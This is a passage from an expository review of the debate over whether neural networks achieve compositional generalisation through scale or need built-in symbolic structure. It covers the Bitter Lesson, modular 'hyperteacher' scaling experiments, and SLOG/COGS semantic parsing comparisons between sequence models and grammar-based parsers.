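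The correct answer in each of these tasks is a sequence of segments joined end to end, which is what the transport decoder produces. A network whose structure matched the task therefore had a large advantage on three small geometric problems. Sargsyan presents the work as an answer to failures on SCAN and COGS, and writes that such failures "persist as models scale", but tests no language task. On SCAN, at least, researchers had almost eliminated those failures by using a pretrained model with suitable prompting.

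## The case that scale is enough

The opposing case starts with *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Sutton argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, using more computation helps more than building in human knowledge. Researchers rely on human knowledge, he says, because they plan as if the available computation were fixed, which would make that knowledge one of the only ways to do better.

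His first example is chess. Most researchers in computer chess were trying to use human understanding of the game when, in 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical systems beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features with deep networks.

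Sutton concludes that designers should build in only general methods, chiefly search and learning, and let these find the structure of the world. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out, which would rule out equivariance. But the vision example is less clear-cut than the others because, as Sutton notes, modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is also Marcus's best example of useful built-in structure. Sutton also accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so both sides can explain why a small network with built-in structure might beat a plain network of the same size. They disagree only about whether the advantage lasts as models grow.

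Sutton is not sure that large language models confirm the lesson. Rogers (2026) quotes him saying on a September 2025 podcast that the models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that learning to imitate people gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, but Sutton disagreed. People wrote the text that these models learn from, so it already contains grammar. A network that learns the algebra of language from such text relies heavily on human knowledge, even if no designer built any into it.

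### Can a network learn to use symbols?

Browning and LeCun make a similar argument about symbols in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agree with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but they think a network can learn to do this from examples of people using symbols correctly, just as it learns other patterns. Marcus responded to their essay in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*.

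Browning and LeCun also object to building in a module of discrete rules. Training needs a smooth function, and such a module is not smooth, so the training algorithm cannot adjust anything through it. They expect that the module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They add that researchers have tried hybrid systems since the 1980s, and that many of these did much worse than neural networks.

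Critics have dismissed neural networks several times. In the 1960s the networks could not compute non-linear functions. Later they were hard to train, then lacked data and computing power, and then depended on data that people had labelled by hand. Researchers overcame each problem, so Browning and LeCun treat poor symbolic reasoning as another problem that can be overcome, while Marcus considers it a fundamental limit.

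Browning and LeCun concede that current systems are unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle, or put the harness on the squirrel. This failure of binding could mean that the system has some symbolic reasoning and needs more, if that ability comes in degrees, or that it has none, if the ability is all or nothing. Browning and LeCun also write that nobody can build human-like intelligence "just by scaling up". They claim that networks can learn symbolic reasoning, but allow that this may take more than size.

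*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* extends the argument with recent results from mathematics, where one would expect built-in symbols to help most. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It performed at silver-medal level, but people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. In 2025 a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached gold-medal level. General-purpose language models have since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, and settled the unit distance conjecture.

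The newer of the two Olympiad systems also had a year of other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing Lean, but it does show that a system can do very well without it. The essay acknowledges that the models behind the newer results may have written programs or used formal tools to check their work, and compares this to a mathematician using an algebra package. On this view, symbol systems are tools outside the mind. People and networks both learn them with effort and make mistakes with them, as the many flawed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture suggest.

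### Matching people on the old tests

Griffiths, Lake (a co-creator of SCAN) and colleagues make the case within cognitive science in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They consider three abilities that cognitive scientists have taken as evidence that the mind works with symbols: compositionality, productivity and fast learning from a few examples. They argue that modern networks are comparable to people on all three, if researchers hold both to the same standard.

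As evidence of compositionality, proponents of scale point out that language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They also think Fodor and Pylyshyn set too high a standard, because people rely on shortcuts that depart from strict rules. In both people and language models, knowledge of the world interferes with judging whether an argument is logically valid.

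As evidence of productivity, Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a small early OpenAI language model, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks have more trouble with very long or deeply nested sentences. But people also fail on some deeply nested sentences, and researchers have attributed this to limited memory rather than a missing rule. Griffiths and colleagues think the same may be true of some of the networks' failures.

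Fast learning depends on inductive bias, which differs between networks trained from scratch and pretrained ones. One way to give a network a better bias is meta-learning. Instead of learning one task, the network works through a long series of small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and a few test questions, and training rewards it for answering the questions correctly. If the questions always require new combinations of what the examples contained, the network practises combining them. Lake and Baroni used this method in 2023 with a standard architecture. Their network handled familiar words in new combinations, and it matched the variety of people's answers, including their departures from the rules, better than purely symbolic models did.

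*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly distinguishes learning by changing a network's weights from learning from examples in the prompt. A network that failed a compositional test when it learned through its weights could pass when it learned from the prompt, after meta-learning on a series of small tasks. Large language models also pass, although nobody trained them this way. The reason is less clear, according to the paper, which mentions a suggestion that at a large enough scale, some of the training text rewards a model for combining ideas from earlier in the same passage.

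Griffiths and colleagues make several concessions:

- **Data.** Language models learn from trillions of words, and a person hears or reads an estimated 10 to 100 million. That is a difference of at least 10,000 times, and models trained on a human-sized amount have much less impressive language abilities.
- **Brittleness.** A change in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Image models still make mistakes with binding, with many attributes at once and with rare combinations.
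- **Architecture.** Newer architectures did not solve the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. Even perfectly systematic training data do not reliably make a network generalise systematically.
- **Symbolic training data.** All the successful networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

Because of the last point, Griffiths and colleagues do not dismiss symbols. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. Grammar and logic may describe the problem correctly even if neither the brain nor the network follows their rules step by step. Networks that have these abilities defeat the old argument that only a symbolic mind could have them. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether the networks succeed by implementing symbols internally, which was one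 of the two options in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. The efficiency argument for built-in structure also survives, since the networks' abilities don't show how little data they might have needed with that structure.

### Why a rule can be cheaper than a list

The theoretical argument for scale is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a mapping. A program for a mapping with arbitrary answers has to list them all, whereas a program for a rule stays short however many cases the rule covers.

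*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. Each gets a code of two binary digits. Of the 256 ways to assign the codes, 24 give every object a different code. Of these, 8 are compositional, with one digit for colour and the other for shape. (Colour can be the first digit or the second, and 0 and 1 can be swapped in each digit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2.) The other 16 have no such pattern.

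With four objects the rule saves almost nothing, since picking out one of 8 mappings takes 3 bits and picking out one of 24 takes about 4.6. With 1,000 objects, described by three attributes with ten possible values each, the same counting gives about 68 bits for a compositional code and about 8,500 for an arbitrary one. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) proves that a compositional mapping has much lower complexity than a typical one that also gives every object its own code.

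A network that memorises only has to store the answers in its training data, at about 10 bits each in this example. This takes fewer bits than the rule for the first six objects and more from the seventh onwards, because each new combination in the training data adds to what the network must store but doesn't make the rule longer. A learner biased towards simple solutions should therefore shift towards the rule as the number of combinations grows.

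This argument measures a rule's complexity by the length of a program, but a neural network consists of neurons and weights. A rule with a short program could still require many neurons and weights to compute, or training might never find it.

### Building tasks from modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) address both problems in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They study families of tasks in which each task combines up to K of M modules. The number of combinations grows roughly as M to the power K. For example, there are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32.

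Their definition of a compositional family requires that different combinations give different tasks, and that the program that does the combining not grow exponentially with K. The second condition excludes families in which each combination has its own arbitrary result, as "high seas" does in Zadrozny's table.

Most of their experiments use a family that they call the hyperteacher. The task for a combination z is to compute

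f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x),

where the sum runs over the modules that the task uses.

- x is the input, a list of 16 random numbers between −1 and 1.
- Θₖ is module k, a fixed table of random weights.
- zₖ is the strength of module k in this task: between 0.5 and 1 if the task uses the module, and 0 if it doesn't.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Ω is another fixed table, the same for every task, which turns the result into 16 output numbers.

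Each task is a small neural network whose weights are a weighted sum of its modules. The learner is a plain multilayer perceptron, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. It has to produce f(x) from x and a description of z. It has no access to the modules, and nothing in its architecture separates one module from another.

Redhardt and colleagues prove that a perceptron can compute the whole family cheaply. For any permitted error ε, there is one that stays within ε of the hyperteacher using a number of neurons of order

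1/√ε + M.

The proof constructs the network, which first adds up the modules' weights in proportion to z. This is easy because a layer already computes weighted sums. The network then has to multiply the combined weights by the input x. A perceptron cannot multiply two of its own signals directly, so the proof uses the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, which needs only sums and squares. ReLU neurons can approximate the square function with short straight lines. With n lines between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so with 50 lines it is at most 0.0001. Making the error 100 times smaller takes 10 times as many lines, which is where 1/√ε comes from.

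The result does not depend on K. Each new module adds a fixed number of neurons, however many new combinations it creates, whereas a list of all the tasks would grow exponentially. So for this family, an ordinary network can represent the rule compactly, as a program can.

### What happened as data and models grew

Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks in each family and tested the trained perceptrons on those. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

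Generalisation improved as the number of modules or components grew, with the same share of tasks held out. Networks trained on larger task families therefore saw more combinations, but the number of training tasks a network needed to reach an R² above 0.95 grew much more slowly than the family did. Given enough data, larger networks also generalised better, even though they have more room to memorise.

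The result did not depend on a convenient description of the task. In one test with M = 16 and K = 3, they described z to the network in six ways:

| Description of the task | R² on new combinations | R² when reading the modules from the description | R² when reading them from the third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list z itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| z after a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
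| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| z scrambled by an invertible network | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| z with its intervals shuffled | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Example inputs and outputs | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

The last two columns give scores for linear decoders, which try to recover z as a weighted sum of the available numbers. A negative score means the decoder does worse than guessing the average. The last three descriptions hide the modules from such a decoder, and networks needed to be larger for some of them.

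The findings held in two variations. One used a deeper hyperteacher with three hidden layers, which was harder to learn. In the other, the network chose actions in a grid world where each task combined several preferences. Its accuracy on new combinations was 92% for the three simple descriptions and 82–84% for the two scrambled ones that Redhardt and colleagues could test.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. Redhardt and colleagues do not establish when gradient descent, the standard training method, is sure to find it, and they rely on earlier evidence that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. Experiments in a different setting suggest that this tendency exists but may not last. In them, a transformer sees a few pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and has to predict the next output. It can memorise the rules used in training and pick the one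 that fits, or it can learn a general method for working out any such rule.

Transformers trained on few rules can learn the general method first and later abandon it for memorising. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) finds a clear threshold in the number of training rules, above which the transformers never left the general method. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar threshold for another kind of task. But *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that even above the threshold, transformers kept moving closer to the memorised solution as well as the general one, and suggests that with enough training they would probably switch to memorising. In the mathematical model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks likewise rises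 during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

The hyperteacher is probably safer from this kind of reversal. In the regression experiments, a network that has memorised the training rules predicts the training data better than one using the general method. In the hyperteacher, the general rule gives exactly the right answer on every training task, so memorising cannot improve on it.

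### What the training tasks have to cover

However many training tasks there are, Redhardt and colleagues say they must meet two conditions. Every module must appear in at least one task, which they call compositional support. The tasks must also be connected, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.

The first condition is obvious, because a network cannot learn a module that it never encounters. A small example shows why the second is needed. In a hyperteacher that adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, modules A and C each send x to the first neuron and −x to the second. Each module alone gives |x|, and the two together give 2|x|. If the two neurons are swapped in module C only, C alone still gives |x|, but A and C together cancel and give 0. Training on A alone and C alone produces the same data in both cases, so no learner can tell from this data which combined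 output is right, however large the learner is and however many examples it trains on.

Generalisation got worse when Redhardt and colleagues broke either condition in their experiments. It also got worse when a few modules were rare in training, though not when a few were especially common. They explain the effect of rare modules with the same argument about resources, that a network can memorise the few tasks containing a rare module without learning what the module does.

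SCAN's "jump" test appears to violate the second condition, because "jump" appeared in training only by itself. Training a larger network on the same commands probably would not fix this. People still understand "jump twice" because they assume that "jump" is a verb like the others. A plain network trained from scratch has no source for that assumption, whereas an equivariant network has it built in and a pretrained model may have learned it from other text.

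### Reading the parts from inside the network

In the table, the modules were hard to decode from the scrambled descriptions but easy to decode from the third hidden layer. The networks had apparently learned to identify which modules were in use and represent them in a linearly decodable form. Redhardt and colleagues found that networks generalised better when the modules were easier to decode. Across the six descriptions and a range of model sizes, decodability accounted for 84–93% of the variation in generalisation.

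Giving a network the modules in a clean form did not ensure that it used them as separate parts. The modules are easy to read from z, but among the networks that received z directly, those that failed to generalise lost this information in their deeper layers.

They also prove that some decoder must exist for any model that succeeds on nearly all tasks. If the model is right more than 99% of the time, and any two different tasks agree on less than 80% of inputs, the decoder can recover z from the task description at least 90% of the time. The theorem does not show that the decoder is linear, which they found only by experiment.

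They then tested four image generators on 27 kinds of prompt, such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Another AI model judged whether each image contained the right parts. The generators succeeded more often on prompts whose parts were easier to decode from inside the generator. Decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This is a correlation across kinds of prompt, so whatever makes some prompts easier may also make their parts easier to decode.

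### How far the result reaches

Redhardt and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their scaling experiments use synthetic data, because controlling which combinations a network sees requires knowing how the data were generated, which nobody knows for real data. The networks also drew fresh inputs throughout training, so only the number of different tasks was limited. Architecture still mattered, since a transformer needed fewer training tasks than a perceptron to reach the same level. Redhardt and colleagues take this as evidence that built-in assumptions affect how much data a network needs.

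The hyperteacher is also an easy kind of composition in one respect, because it adds its modules together, so "A with B" and "B with A" are the same task. As the noun vectors showed, who chased whom can't be recovered from a sum. The perceptrons had to identify which modules were present and how strong each was, but not which module filled which role. The held-out tasks also combined no more modules than the training tasks, so the experiments test systematicity but not productivity.

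Transformers show a similar benefit from size on a task where order does matter. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented facts linking one entity to another, and tested whether they could chain two facts into a conclusion absent from the training data. Larger models were consistently better at this. The same models also had to learn an analogy by matching each entity in one set to its counterpart in another set with the same pattern of relations. Size did not help steadily on this task. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never succeeded, those with 128 or 256 often did, and those with 512 had more difficulty again. Deeper models had similar trouble, but Minegishi and colleagues warn that this may come from training settings rather than from size itself.

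In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested pretrained language models on a program-writing task. Given three pairs of grids, a model had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, using a language of 119 basic operations. The models could not do this at all before further training. Ma and Anand trained them on 450 one-operation programs and either 100 or 250 two-operation programs, then tested them on 500 new two-operation tasks. They counted a task as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct.

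| Parameters | Solved after 100 two-operation examples | Solved after 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17.0% | 29.6% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 33.6% |
| 32 billion | 25.4% | 36.6% |

Larger models did better, but giving the smallest model 2.5 times as many examples helped it more than increasing its parameters eightfold. The examples also had to require composition. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for instance, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language. When all the two-operation training programs had shortcuts of this kind, the 8-billion-parameter model solved at most 1% of the test tasks. When the programs had no such shortcuts but the three example pairs also fit a simpler program, it solved 6.9%. A bias towards simple solutions leads to the right rule only when the data rule out simpler wrong rules.

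The gains did not extend far beyond the depth seen in training. After training on 250 two-operation programs, the 8-billion-parameter model solved only 2.2% of tasks that needed three operations.

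## Grammar rules against sequence models in semantic parsing

Semantic parsing allows the most direct comparison of the two approaches, because researchers have run both kinds of system on the same test sentences. Sequence models read a sentence and write out its logical form symbol by symbol, with no built-in grammar. In a neuro-symbolic parser, a network makes a small decision about each word, and fixed rules build the logical form from those decisions. On SLOG, the benchmark with 17 kinds of unfamiliar structure, the best sequence models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 got about 40% of the logical forms right. The leading parsers with a built-in grammar have scored between 71% and 91%, though the grammar does not account for all of the difference.

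### From words to a logical form

Zichao Wei describes one such parser in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (July 2026). The parser uses types from combinatory categorial grammar, a theory of syntax that the linguist Mark Steedman developed. S stands for a sentence and NP for a noun phrase, and a slash shows what is missing and on which side. "Ran" has the type `S\NP` because it needs a noun phrase on its left to make a sentence, while something of type `S/NP` needs one on its right. "Chased" has the type `(S\NP)/NP`. It first takes its object on the right, and the result, `S\NP`, takes its subject on the left.

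Wei works through the sentence "The dog chased the cat beside a car":

1. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. The parser then drops function words such as "the" and "a", which leaves "dog chased cat beside car".
2. A small trained layer gives each remaining word one of 26 types. "Dog", "cat" and "car" get `NP`, "chased" gets `(S\NP)/NP`, and "beside" gets `PP/NP`, meaning that it needs a noun phrase on its right.
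3. Fixed rules merge neighbouring pieces, shorter ones first, until a single S covers the sentence.
4. Some merges record a relation between two words. Together these relations make up the logical form.

| Left piece | Right piece | Result | Relation recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside | car | `NP\NP` | none |
| cat | beside car | `NP` | the car modifies the cat ("beside") |
| chased | cat beside car | `S\NP` | the cat is the theme |
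| dog | chased cat beside car | `S` | the dog is the agent |

Only the second step involves training. The rules assign roles by position, so a noun phrase to the right of "chased" becomes the theme and one to the left becomes the agent.

This design helps with modified noun phrases as subjects, which SLOG and COGS leave out of training. In "The cat beside a car chased the dog", the words get the same types as before. "Cat beside car" merges into an NP, and `S\NP` accepts any NP on its left, so the parser needs no new rule. The rules also stop the parser from making the car the one that chased the dog, because merging "car" with "chased dog" would give an S, and no rule could then attach "cat" and "beside" to it. The parser gets the sentence right if the network tags the five words correctly.

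### A grammar without left and right

AM-Parser, which Groschwitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, follows the same plan with a different algebra. Its network tags each word with a small graph. For example, the graph for "cooked" has a node for the cooking and open slots for the agent and the theme. The apply operation fills a slot with another word's graph, and the modify operation attaches an optional addition such as "beside a car". The result is a graph of the whole sentence's meaning.

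The algebra names each slot but does not specify which side of the word its filler appears on, so the network has to learn from examples that the agent of "cooked" stands to its left. Wei points out that the designers had a good reason for this, because they built the algebra for Abstract Meaning Representation, a way of writing meanings as graphs that ignore word order.

Word order matters in SLOG, though. Li and colleagues report that for "What did Emma sell to Liam?", AM-Parser produced a logical form in which something unnamed sold Emma to Liam. The network had chosen a graph for "sell" with the agent and theme slots swapped. Each slot was filled, as the algebra requires, so the rules did not exclude the mistake.

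### The scores on SLOG

Li and colleagues tested a transformer trained from scratch and two pretrained models: T5-base, a Google model that turns one text into another, and LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. These three models and AM-Parser all scored above 99% on ordinary test sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct logical forms on the unfamiliar structures, with the last three columns averaged over groups of SLOG's categories.

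| System | All 17 categories | Shifted positions (5) | Nesting depth (6) | Questions (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 27.1 | 16.4 | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| T5-base | 40.6 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 59.8 |
| LLaMA | 40.1 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 35.8 |
| AM-Parser | 70.8 | 55.6 | 99.9 | 54.4 |
| Directed types, BERT-base | 75.9 | 85.5 | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| Directed types, DeBERTa-v3-large | 90.7 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 93.3 |

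The shifted-position group puts modified nouns in new positions or moves the gap in a relative clause, as in "the cat that Emma gave a cake to". Wei replaced BERT with DeBERTa-v3-large, a larger pretrained model.

On COGS, the older benchmark, Li and colleagues report overall scores of 83% for the sequence model T5 and 78% for AM-Parser. On the structural cases alone, T5 scored 3% and AM-Parser 90%, so the overall scores hide AM-Parser's large advantage on structure.

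Sequence models tend to connect a verb to the nearest noun. In "A cat on the mat froze", they often parsed the mat as the thing that froze. T5 got 0.8% of modified subjects right and LLaMA 28.9%. Both scored about 98% on sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat", where the modifier comes at the end. On sentences like "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where the modifier separates the verb from "a fish", T5 fell to 9.7% and LLaMA to 36.3%. The separation also made the task harder for AM-Parser, but its score fell much less, from 93.6% to 77.9%.

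The gap is widest on deep nesting, such as centre embedding, in which clauses sit inside one another, as in "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". At depths of 5 to 12, deeper than any in training, T5 and LLaMA scored 0%, while AM-Parser scored 99.5%.

Length explains some of this. The sequence models got no deeper sentences right when the answer was longer than any in training. But when Li and colleagues looked only at sentences with answers within the training length, T5 and LLaMA still scored 0% on centre embedding. They scored 37% and 46% on chains of phrases such as "the cat in the box on the mat on the bed", where AM-Parser scored 100%.

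People cannot follow centre embedding at these depths either. The chains of phrases are a better test, because people can understand long ones without much trouble.

A transformer trained from scratch fails partly for a trivial reason. SLOG's target outputs number variables by word position, so longer sentences need higher numbers than any in training. Moisio and colleagues consider the deeper-nesting cases practically impossible for such a model because it would have to write symbols it had never seen. This explanation is weaker for T5 and LLaMA, which saw larger numbers in pretraining.

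### How much of the gap is notation

Li and colleagues also ran the sequence models with a simpler way of writing the answers. In SLOG's usual notation, "A cat slept" becomes

`cat(x1) AND sleep.agent(x2, x1)`

and in the simpler one it becomes

`sleep(agent=cat)`

The sentences and the held-out structures stayed the same. The scores changed a great deal:

| Model | Usual notation | Simpler notation | Modified subjects, usual | Modified subjects, simpler |
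|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 27.1 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| T5-base | 40.6 | 72.7 | 0.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA | 40.1 | 71.3 | 28.9 | 93.4 |

With the simpler notation, the two pretrained models roughly match the 70.8% that AM-Parser scores with the usual notation. Li and colleagues warn against this comparison because the simpler notation loses information. It gives "A cat wanted to sleep" the same formula as a sentence saying that a cat wanted a different cat to sleep. Li and colleagues had to exclude sentences with repeated nouns to keep the answers unambiguous. AM-Parser also cannot produce the simpler notation.

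Even so, the result changes how the 40% should be interpreted. A model that gets 93% of modified subjects right in one notation and 29% in another can evidently work out who did what in those sentences, but often makes mistakes writing it down. In the usual notation, it has to count words to refer to each thing. A neuro-symbolic parser doesn't have to count, because it attaches its types to the words themselves and gets the positions from them.

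Pretraining still mattered, since the model trained from scratch gained almost nothing from the simpler notation. Even with that notation, T5 reached only 7.8% and LLaMA 9.4% on deep centre embedding. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, gave T5 extra pretraining in which it carried out artificial changes to sentence structure. Two versions of this improved on T5 by 8 and 14 percentage points on deep centre embedding in the simpler notation. This method adds a bias towards structure through training data instead of fixed rules, but the gain is small compared with AM-Parser's near-perfect score.

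Smaller details of the notation also matter. T5's overall score on SLOG would fall from 40.6% to 23.4% if the scoring did not allow for reordered statements and renamed variables. Even with that allowance, Moisio and colleagues found that the order of statements affected results. In questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", transformers often wrote the question mark, which stands for the unknown person, in more than one place. They did this in 63.2% of answers when the statements followed the order of the words, and in 18.1% when the statement about the jacket came before the roles.

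### What the designer knew about the test

Wei's parser has about 30,000 trained parameters, but they sit on top of BERT, which has 110 million and stays fixed during training. BERT's pretraining text almost certainly contained many of the structures that SLOG holds out, and the small trained layer only has to turn BERT's vectors into types. The parser's small number of trained parameters therefore doesn't show that a grammar lets a tiny network match a huge one.

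Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because T5 and LLaMA were pretrained too. LLaMA has more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base, yet it scored 36 percentage points lower than the parser built on BERT-base. The comparison shows only that when both systems used a good pretrained network, the one with grammar rules did much better in the usual notation. It provides little evidence about how efficiently a network could learn language from scratch.

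The result also depends heavily on the choice of pretrained network. Wei tried nine, and eight of them gave overall scores between 69.8% and 79.9%, while DeBERTa-v3-large reached 90.7%. Larger versions were not reliably better, since ModernBERT-large scored 69.8% and the smaller ModernBERT-base 79.9%. Wei does not know why DeBERTa does so well, but suggests that its form of attention may make the position and direction of words easier to extract. The 90.7% is the best of nine scores on the test set itself, so it probably overstates what the same design would achieve on a new benchmark.

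A larger advantage comes from the rules. Wei chose the 26 types to cover the structures in the benchmarks. Twenty cover COGS, four cover the relative clauses and questions that SLOG adds, and two resolve ambiguous roles in verbs like "give" and in relative clauses that end in "to". Of the 37 rules for combining types, 19 deal with relative clauses and questions. Wei checked the rules against the test answers and found that, given the right types, they recover the right relations in 99.92% of the test sentences that have any. The symbolic half of the parser was therefore almost perfect on SLOG by design, and the experiment measured how often the network supplied the right types.

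Wei's program also derives the training types from the correct logical forms. This is legitimate, since every system learns from those forms, but it gives the parser an intermediate step that T5 and LLaMA had to learn unaided. The scoring is also slightly more lenient, because it compares relations between words and ignores whether a noun had "the" or "a", which a sequence model must write correctly. That probably makes little difference, because the model can copy the article from the sentence.

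The parser's success is still meaningful. A linguist who knows English can write down in advance that a modified noun phrase is still a noun phrase, and advocates of built-in structure recommend using exactly this kind of knowledge. But when a designer does so, SLOG tests the grammar on sentences the designer had in mind. AM-Parser, which its designers built for another purpose, is better evidence of how a grammar handles sentences its designers did not anticipate. It scored 0% on questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?".

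Li and colleagues trace that failure to a built-in assumption. AM-Parser links the words of a sentence into a tree, and the version they tested allows only trees whose links do not cross when drawn above the sentence. In this question, the link between "saw" and "what" has to cross the link to the main verb, "say", so the parser could not produce the right tree however it was trained. Another version that permits crossing links scored 36% on these questions but did worse on most other categories.

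### Does direction explain the difference?

Wei argues that directed types help when a phrase moves to the other side of the verb, but should make no difference when nesting gets deeper. The scores with BERT-base fit this argument. The directed parser beat AM-Parser in all 5 shifted-position categories, by an average of 29.9 points, and lost to it in all 6 nesting categories, by an average of 31.9 points.

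A breakdown of the categories makes the pattern less tidy:

| Category | Directed types, BERT-base | AM-Parser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the indirect object ("the cat that Emma gave a cake to") | 96.9 | 0.0 | +96.9 |
| Modified subject ("the cat on the mat") | 92.8 | 57.6 | +35.2 |
| Modified indirect object ("to a cat on the mat") | 97.6 | 90.4 | +7.2 |
| Relative clause on the subject | 61.9 | 55.8 | +6.1 |
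| Relative clause on the indirect object | 78.4 | 74.4 | +4.0 |

The first row contributes about two-thirds of the average gain. Li and colleagues attribute AM-Parser's score of zero in that row to the network, which failed to choose word graphs that were rare in training. Wei added a type specifically for this construction, so the category doesn't isolate the effect of direction. The differences in the last three rows are smaller than the variation between training runs. The results on modified subjects and on questions like "What did Emma sell to Liam?" are the best evidence for Wei's theory. On those questions, the directed parser scored 96.3% and AM-Parser scored 29.4%.

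The losses on nesting come mostly from clauses inside clauses, as in "Ava said that Emma liked that Max believed that the cat slept". The directed parser scored about 18% on these, and AM-Parser 100%. But individual training runs of the directed parser ranged from 0% to 99.6%, so its grammar can handle such sentences, but the network often mistagged them. With DeBERTa, its scores rose to 82% at depth 3 and 65% at greater depths. In the other nesting categories, the gap was 19 points for deep centre embedding and less than 6 for the rest.

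Wei concedes that the two parsers also differ in the number of types, the training method and the way they produce relations, and that nobody can remove direction from this kind of grammar without writing a new one. With BERT-base, the directed parser's overall lead, 75.9% against 70.8%, is smaller than the standard deviation across its runs (6.4 points). With DeBERTa the lead is far too large to be due to chance, although AM-Parser scores higher on one shifted-position category, relative clauses on subjects (55.8% against 52.0%).

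### Learning the rules by local updates

If the rules contribute so much, a network might be able to learn them. Wei (2026) tried this in April, three months before the directed parser, in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. The system also starts with BERT, but reduces each word's vector to one of 32 codes, which discards most of the vector's information about the rest of the sentence.

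The codes then go into a neural cellular automaton, a row of cells, one for each word. At every step, each cell updates its state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The same small network performs every update. Information travels one cell per step, so distant words can affect each other only after many steps. In training, Wei gradually raised the number of steps from 1 to 60. After the last step, a single layer maps each cell's state to a type. The system has about 81,000 trained parameters in addition to BERT.

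It scored 67.3% on SLOG, close to AM-Parser, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs. In 9 of the 17 categories it scored 100% in every run. In two more, both questions about the subject, it scored 100% in nine of ten runs, and Wei counts these too, for a total of 11. These include all six nesting categories, so a rule learned from sentences with at most four levels also worked at twelve, where T5 and LLaMA had scored 0% on centre embedding. In a single run on COGS, it got all 18 lexical cases and two of the three structural ones fully right, but failed on every modified subject.

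The failures are just as clear-cut. Wei sorted the test sentences by grammatical pattern and found that the system got either every sentence of a pattern right or none. For example, its 41.4% on questions with modified nouns combines 414 questions about subjects, or in the passive, with 586 questions about the object of an active verb. All of the first set were right and all of the second were wrong. Wei traces all 5,539 failures to two operations that, on this account, never occur in training:

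- A modified noun phrase stands to the left of the main verb, as in "A cake that Liam found was investigated by the cat". In training, modifiers appear only to the right.
- A question removes an object from an active verb, as in "What did a mouse award to a girl?". The verb then has to take a type with one argument fewer.

The account of modifiers fits the training data, but the account of questions relies on the mistaken description of SLOG's training set as having no questions. The set includes questions that remove the object of an active verb, such as "What did Emma see?". So the system was most likely trained on this operation with simple verbs like "see" but failed to apply it to verbs like "give". That would be a failure of compositional generalisation in the ordinary sense rather than a gap in the data.

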